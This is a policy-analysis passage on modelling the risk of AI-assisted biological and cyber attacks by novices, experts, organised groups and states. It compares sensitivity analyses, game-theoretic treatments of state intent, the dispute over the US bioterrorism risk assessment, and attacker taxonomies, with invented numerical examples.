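When a spending decision depends on the number of attempts, it also matters who would make them. Counting disaffected biology graduates and judging one government's war plans require different research, and money spent on one does little for the other. The published models allow only a patchy comparison between attackers of different levels. In the table, "computed" means that the authors ran a sensitivity analysis, "stated" means that they named the main uncertainty in words, and "inferred" means that the log-variance shares follow from their published ranges.

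| Attackers | Model | Leading source of uncertainty | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, epidemics | Righetti | Intent and severity, 33% each | Inferred |
| Experts, epidemics | Righetti | Intent and severity, 38% each | Stated and inferred |
| States, epidemics | None with parameter ranges | Unknown | No model |
| Amateurs and small teams, cybercrime (OC1–OC2) | Murray and colleagues | None stands out | Computed |
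| Individual professionals with AI, worms (OC2) | Halstead and Righetti | Capability, 55% | Inferred |
| Criminal groups, ransomware against small firms (OC3) | Murray and colleagues | None stands out | Computed |
| The same | The same | Number of attackers without AI, success with the AI of 2025 | Inferred |
| Criminal groups, worms (OC3) | Halstead and Righetti | Capability, 65% | Inferred |
| Second-tier cyber states, worms (OC4) | Halstead and Righetti | Damage, 51% | Inferred |
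| Leading states, worms (OC5) | Halstead and Righetti | Damage, 74%, or willingness, 74% | Inferred |
| States, sabotage and espionage (OC4–OC5) | Murray and colleagues | None stands out | Computed |

(For leading states and worms, damage leads under the authors' narrow range for willingness, and willingness leads under the wider range that one event in 26 years allows.)

Nobody has published the parameter ranges needed to rank the inputs for state biological programmes. The biological models that have parameter ranges cover only individuals and very small groups. The 2020 chain model includes a government but contains no measurements of it, and the forecasting surveys give estimates only of the total risk. It is also unclear how much AI would help a state programme. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in February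 2026 it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

The novice row uses Righetti's ranges for people with STEM bachelor's degrees. For this group, as for PhDs, intent and severity tie as the largest sources of uncertainty because each has a hundredfold range. The main difference between the groups is the share of uncertainty that comes from laboratory success, which is 21% for bachelor's holders and 10% for PhDs. If severity means the average toll over many epidemics, its range narrows to elevenfold and intent becomes the largest source in both groups, at 44% for bachelor's holders and 52% for PhDs.

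In the worm model, capability is the main uncertainty for weaker attackers, and damage is the main uncertainty for stronger ones. Hardly anyone doubts that a leading state could build a worm, so the remaining uncertainty is whether it would and how far the worm would spread. The indices computed for the nine cyber models don't show this pattern, but they rest almost entirely on simulated experts, who tended to give every factor a similar range.

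### Three attackers with invented ranges

This small example isolates the effect of the attacker's level from differences between particular models. The numbers below are invented, and each is the ratio between the high and low ends of a 90% range. A value of 30, for instance, could represent a rate of intent between one and thirty per million. The four factors are independent and multiply together.

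| Attacker | Intent | Success without AI | AI uplift | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, range | 30 | 100 | 10 | 30 |
| Novice, share of uncertainty | 23% | 43% | 11% | 23% |
| Expert, range | 30 | 5 | 2 | 100 |
| Expert, share of uncertainty | 32% | 7% | 1% | 59% |
| State, range | 100 | 2 | 1.5 | 100 |
| State, share of uncertainty | 49% | 1% | 0% | 49% |

Success is the largest source of uncertainty for novices, because it is unclear whether they could do the work at all. For experts it is severity, because they probably could do the work and might also attempt something far deadlier than usual. For states, intent and severity tie. A state can hire as many experts as it needs, but outsiders know little about what it would decide.

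Within each row, the order of the shares is just the order of the ranges, so the widest range always leads. The ranking is therefore no firmer than somebody's judgement that one range is wider than another. Narrowing the leading range from 100-fold to 20-fold is enough to change it for every attacker:

| Attacker | Range narrowed to 20 | Intent | Success without AI | AI uplift | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
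| Novice | Success without AI | 31% | 24% | 14% | 31% |
| Expert | Severity | 49% | 11% | 2% | 38% |
| State | Intent | 29% | 2% | 1% | 69% |

Changes of this size are ordinary. The ranking in the expert row could reverse if the analyst only redefined severity as an average toll, which narrows Righetti's range further than this. The twofold range for a state's success is also a strong assumption, since Montague's estimate of the hardest step's difficulty spans a factor of a thousand. If a state's chance of success were uncertain by a factor of 100, success, intent and severity would each account for a third of the uncertainty.

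AI uplift ranks last in all three original rows, but it would be the only factor left in a ratio of risk with AI to risk without it.

The shares also don't show which attacker deserves attention. If states account for 1% of expected deaths, raising their intent tenfold, from the middle to the top of its hundredfold range, adds only 9% to the total. If states account for half, the same change multiplies the total by more than five.

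### Why a state's intent is a different kind of quantity

In a large population, intent can be treated as a very low average rate. Nobody can predict which of 20 million graduates will turn violent, but the expected number of attacks depends only on the average, which years of case counts slowly help to pin down. Because there are so many opportunities and each is so unlikely to be taken, attacks behave like a Poisson process, in which events occur at random around a steady yearly rate.

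In a state, a few people decide whether to attack, usually in a particular crisis, so there is no large group to average over. Their decision depends on what they hope to gain, whether they expect the attack to work, and what they think would happen if the victim traced it to them. Deterrence and defence can change each of these expectations.

Suppose that a government attacks only if

p × gain > q × cost

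where p is the chance that the attack works and q is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker and retaliates. Outsiders do not know how the government weighs gain against cost. Suppose their middle estimate is that the gain is one twentieth of the cost, with a hundredfold 90% range and a lognormal distribution. The chance that the government attacks is then the chance that gain divided by cost exceeds q/p. (These numbers are also invented.)

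| Chance that the attack works | Chance of retaliation | Resulting chance that the government attacks | Chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 50% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 90% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 90% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

If AI raises the chance that an attack works from 50% to 90%, a successful attack becomes almost five times as likely, because the government is also more willing to try. Better methods of identifying attackers would cancel the rise in willingness. A model that treats intent as an independent input would keep intent at 1.6% in all four rows and miss most of the effect of both AI and deterrence.

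Learning the true value also removes more uncertainty about states than about graduates. An analyst who knew the exact rate of radicalisation among graduates would still not know whether an attack was coming this year, but one who knew that a cabinet had ruled out an attack would know nearly everything that mattered while that decision stood.

### The dispute over the US bioterrorism assessment

Risk analysts have argued for nearly two decades about whether models should assign probabilities to an opponent's decisions. The argument began with the Biological Threat Risk Assessment, a computer model that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) produced in 2006. It covers 28 biological agents and follows an attack through 17 stages, including how often a group attacks, which target and agent it chooses, and whether the authorities stop it. Experts supplied probabilities for the attackers'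 choices as well as for technical events. Their estimates implied an 80% chance that attackers would pick one of just three agents.

In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council advised the government not to use the Department of Homeland Security's model of biological threat risk until it had corrected a long list of faults. The committee wrote that the probability of an attacker's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It wanted models of opponents who watch the country's defences and pick the attack that best serves their aims. The chapter on the model's mathematics, the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, points out that if scientists discovered an agent was much more or less dangerous than they had thought, the model's estimate of deaths would change, but the probability that terrorists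 choose that agent would not.

The committee also objected to the model treating attacks as a Poisson process, because any detected attack, even a failed one, would make both sides change their behaviour and invalidate the attempt rate. The model's formula for repeated attacks was wrong too. If a group that has carried out one successful attack has a 90% chance of succeeding at each further one before the authorities stop it, the expected total is ten attacks. The formula gave 1.25, and the contractor's corrected version gave 91. Errors this large are comparable with the expert uncertainty that a sensitivity analysis is meant to measure.

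The committee recommended dropping the frequency stage. This would make the model simpler and more useful for comparing defences, but the model could no longer estimate expected annual harm. Dropping the stage also removes intent from the ranking of uncertainties, as fixing the number of attacks does. The committee accepted that its approach would give a conservative estimate of risk, because it tests defences against hypothetical attacks designed to defeat them.

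DHS replied that it would adopt all the recommendations it found "credible, substantiated and actionable". Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) gave a fuller defence in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They agree that terrorists are intelligent and may adapt to defences, and they discuss game theory as an additional tool. But they hold that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, whether it concerns terrorists, earthquakes or machinery. On this view, an analyst can judge one attack more likely than another without knowing how an opponent reasons, and anyone dividing up a budget has to make such judgements anyway.

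Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reject the comparison between terrorism and earthquakes because terrorists can respond to the risk estimate itself. If they avoid the attack the defender ranks as most likely, assuming the defender has prepared for it, their response makes the ranking wrong. If they are unsure what would work and copy the attack the defender thinks most likely to succeed, the ranking comes true because they followed it, and a random list would have been just as accurate.

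Keeping the estimate secret does not solve the problem. In Brown and Cox's main example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people. The defender can spend its budget on one attack and cut that attack's toll to 100,000, or split the budget and cut both tolls to 200,000. In a simple analysis, the defender expects the attacker to choose B and spends everything on B. But the attacker may be able to find out beforehand whether B would work, and switch to A if it would not. There is then a 60% chance that the attacker tries B and a 40% chance that the attacker tries A. Splitting the budget would save an expected 576,000 lives, compared with 540,000 if the defender spent it all on B.

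Their figures can be taken a step further. The table gives expected deaths for each thing the attacker might be able to find out.

| What the attacker can find out | Defend A only | Defend B only | Defend both partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether either would work | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

(In the last row, the attacker chooses A if both would work, and does not attack if neither would.)

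Expected deaths vary almost sixfold with what the attacker knows if the defender protects only B, but by only a fifth if the defender splits the money. This is the strongest practical argument for the robust decisions that Brown and Cox recommend, which limit the worst expected loss without requiring a single probability for each attack. An input's influence also depends on the defence, since a well-chosen defence can make uncertainty about the attacker matter much less even if nobody learns anything new about the attacker.

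Another of their examples bears directly on mixing attackers of different levels:

| Attackers | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 succeed (50%) | 10 of 11 succeed (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 succeed (5%) | 100 of 1,000 succeed (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 succeed (46%) | 110 of 1,011 succeed (11%) |

In the combined data, attack A looks four times as likely to succeed as attack B, but for each kind of attacker, B is about twice as likely to succeed as A. The combined figures are misleading because elite attackers, who succeed more often, mostly chose A. A misuse model that pools novices and experts into one success probability could produce the same error, which would lead to a recommendation to strengthen defenses against the attack that is already harder.

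Brown and Cox overstate how poorly experts forecast what other governments will do. They cite Philip Tetlock's research for the claim that such forecasts are slightly less useful than random guesses. In Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments, some people, known as superforecasters, did much better than chance on many such questions. However, few of those questions were about events as rare as a biological attack, and there is little evidence that the skill extends that far.

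The two sides also disagree less than their language suggests. Brown and Cox use probabilities throughout their examples and accept that an analyst can model what an attacker might learn, but they object to experts guessing the final choice directly. A later approach, *adversarial risk analysis*, takes a middle position. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes it as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis that does not assume each side knows what the other knows. The defender uses probability distributions to represent doubt about the attacker's aims and beliefs, works out the attacker's best choice for many random draws, and counts how often each attack is the best choice. The calculation about the hypothetical government above is a very simple case. It produces the probability of attack as an output, as the 2008 committee wanted, although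 somebody still has to estimate how the government weighs gain against cost.

The National Academies, of which the council was part, have not given up on probabilities either. Their *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) explains how to calculate a scenario's probability as a chain of conditional probabilities, and how to revise beliefs as new information arrives, allowing for false alarms and missed warnings.

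The objection seems strongest for states and well-organised groups, which can study defences and wait for a good moment. It is much weaker for novices. They also make choices, but a model of millions of people needs only their average behaviour, and few of them will have read the government's risk assessment. Modellers could reasonably use a rate for the population and a decision model for each state, but none of the published AI misuse models does so. The worm model comes closest because it bases its estimate on states' incentives, but it still enters that estimate as a fixed range.

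### Organised groups

Terrorist organisations, militias and cartels fall between a crowd and a state. They have leaders who make decisions, but there are enough of them to count. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* asks how civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts outside the great powers might combine with AI to increase the harm from catastrophic terrorism. It grades in words how likely each factor is to rise as AI improves:

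| Route | Attempt rate | Success rate | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills carried out of war zones | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility |
| AI-assisted planning | Likely or probable | Likely or probable | Realistic possibility |
| AI-enabled coordination between groups | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility |

The paper assigns moderate confidence to the first two routes and low confidence to the third. For the near term, its grades are mostly lower, and it rates a rise in severity as unlikely by any route.

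Fighters in war zones learn how to use a weapon under real conditions and get past countermeasures, which makes attacks more likely to succeed but doesn't give anyone a new motive. Mexican cartels carried out five drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Cartel members later reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn drone warfare, but most of the growth in attacks came before that, so it can't be evidence of the effect of war-zone experience.

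AI-assisted planning affects the number of attempts as well as their chance of success, partly because it changes the risk of being caught. Unlike a manual, an AI system can answer questions, and a plotter can consult it without telling another person, who might be an informant. People who would once have given up or exposed themselves may therefore go ahead. Several attackers used AI for planning in 2025, though there is little evidence that it made their attacks more effective.

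The grades express confidence that a factor will rise, not how far it will rise. A "highly likely" rise of 10% in the success rate would matter much less than a "realistic possibility" of a tenfold rise in severity. The paper says that its estimate of harm could be too low, especially for biological attacks, where severity in particular may be higher than assumed. This weakly suggests that severity is the leading uncertainty for organised groups.

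The paper adds a constraint on intent that does not apply to loners. Groups with close ties to a local population depend on it for recruits and money, and could lose both through indiscriminate mass killing. The paper also reports that at most one in nine Western jihadists who fought abroad went on to take part in plots at home. That rate is far higher than Righetti's 0.03 per million STEM graduates a year, but it covers much simpler attacks and is not annual. Much of the apparent uncertainty about intent may therefore come from the choice of population. Modellers who start with a small, high-rate group such as returning fighters may not reach the same estimate as those who start with a huge, low-rate group such as all STEM graduates.

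### What makes someone a novice

"Novice" and "expert" are loosely defined even in the policies that AI companies use to decide whether a system is safe to release. Zhang compared the published policies of twelve developers. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, while Microsoft gives a STEM education as an example of medium skill. The same graduate could therefore be a novice in one company's biological tests and medium-skilled in another's, and the two companies could report different uplift for novices only because they define the term differently. Some policies don't describe an attacker. The developer Magic gives one of the most specific descriptions, a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing.

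Instead of three levels, Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Infrastructure has four tiers and the others have five, which allows 12,500 profiles. A small extremist cell, for example, might have little money or equipment but plenty of knowledge and time. It fits none of the three levels well, and modelling it as "expert" would probably overstate its chances in the laboratory.

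The taxonomy covers only what attackers can do and omits their intent. A completed profile could help a modeller estimate success and uplift, but not how many such people exist or how many would attack. For experts and states, it therefore leaves out one of the two inputs that contribute most to uncertainty in the invented example.

### Attackers who move up a level

Zhang's attributes help describe attackers whose level changes because of AI. Prior knowledge determines how large a gap AI has to fill. An expert might use a system as a collaborator, while a beginner might use the same system as a substitute for training. But better advice does not give a beginner a private laboratory, so in biology AI may raise people on one attribute but not on others. In cyberattacks, more of the attributes could change together, because AI agents that carry out a whole chain of tasks can replace some of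 the specialists and much of the time an operation used to need.

A novice who becomes as capable as an expert still belongs to a larger population with its own level of intent. This is why Righetti's AI scenario moves most of the attacks from PhDs to people with bachelor's degrees. Reclassifying such novices as experts would assign them the wrong intent. The error could be large in the worm model, which puts willingness at 98–100% for hobbyists as a class and 2–5% for second-tier states (OC4). If AI enabled hobbyists to mount state-level operations and a modeller reclassified them as OC4, their assumed willingness would fall at least 19-fold, even though AI had changed only their ability. Halstead and Righetti avoid this error by keeping individual hackers in their original class when AI makes them more capable.

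Moving up a level also means that the chance of success without AI and the uplift from AI can't be treated as independent. Suppose that novices' chance of success without AI is somewhere between 0.1% and 10%, and that a very capable AI system would bring it to about 10% wherever in that range it started. The uplift is then 100-fold if the low figure is right, and there is no uplift if the high figure is right. The chance without AI and the uplift are each uncertain by a factor of 100, but their product is known to be close to 10%. A simulation that drew them independently would sometimes combine a 10% chance with a 100-fold uplift and get a probability of 1,000%.

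In the invented example, if AI raised novices to the experts' level, their success with AI would be uncertain by only a factor of five. Intent and severity would then each account for 45% of the uncertainty, and success for 10%. Before then, while nobody knows whether AI has closed the gap, success could be more uncertain than it was without AI. The ransomware estimates fit this pattern, since the range for success is widest with the AI of 2025, but this is weak support because simulated experts supplied the ranges for the cases with AI. If the pattern is real, tests of what novices can do with AI are most valuable during the transition, and research on who would attack becomes relatively more valuable afterwards.
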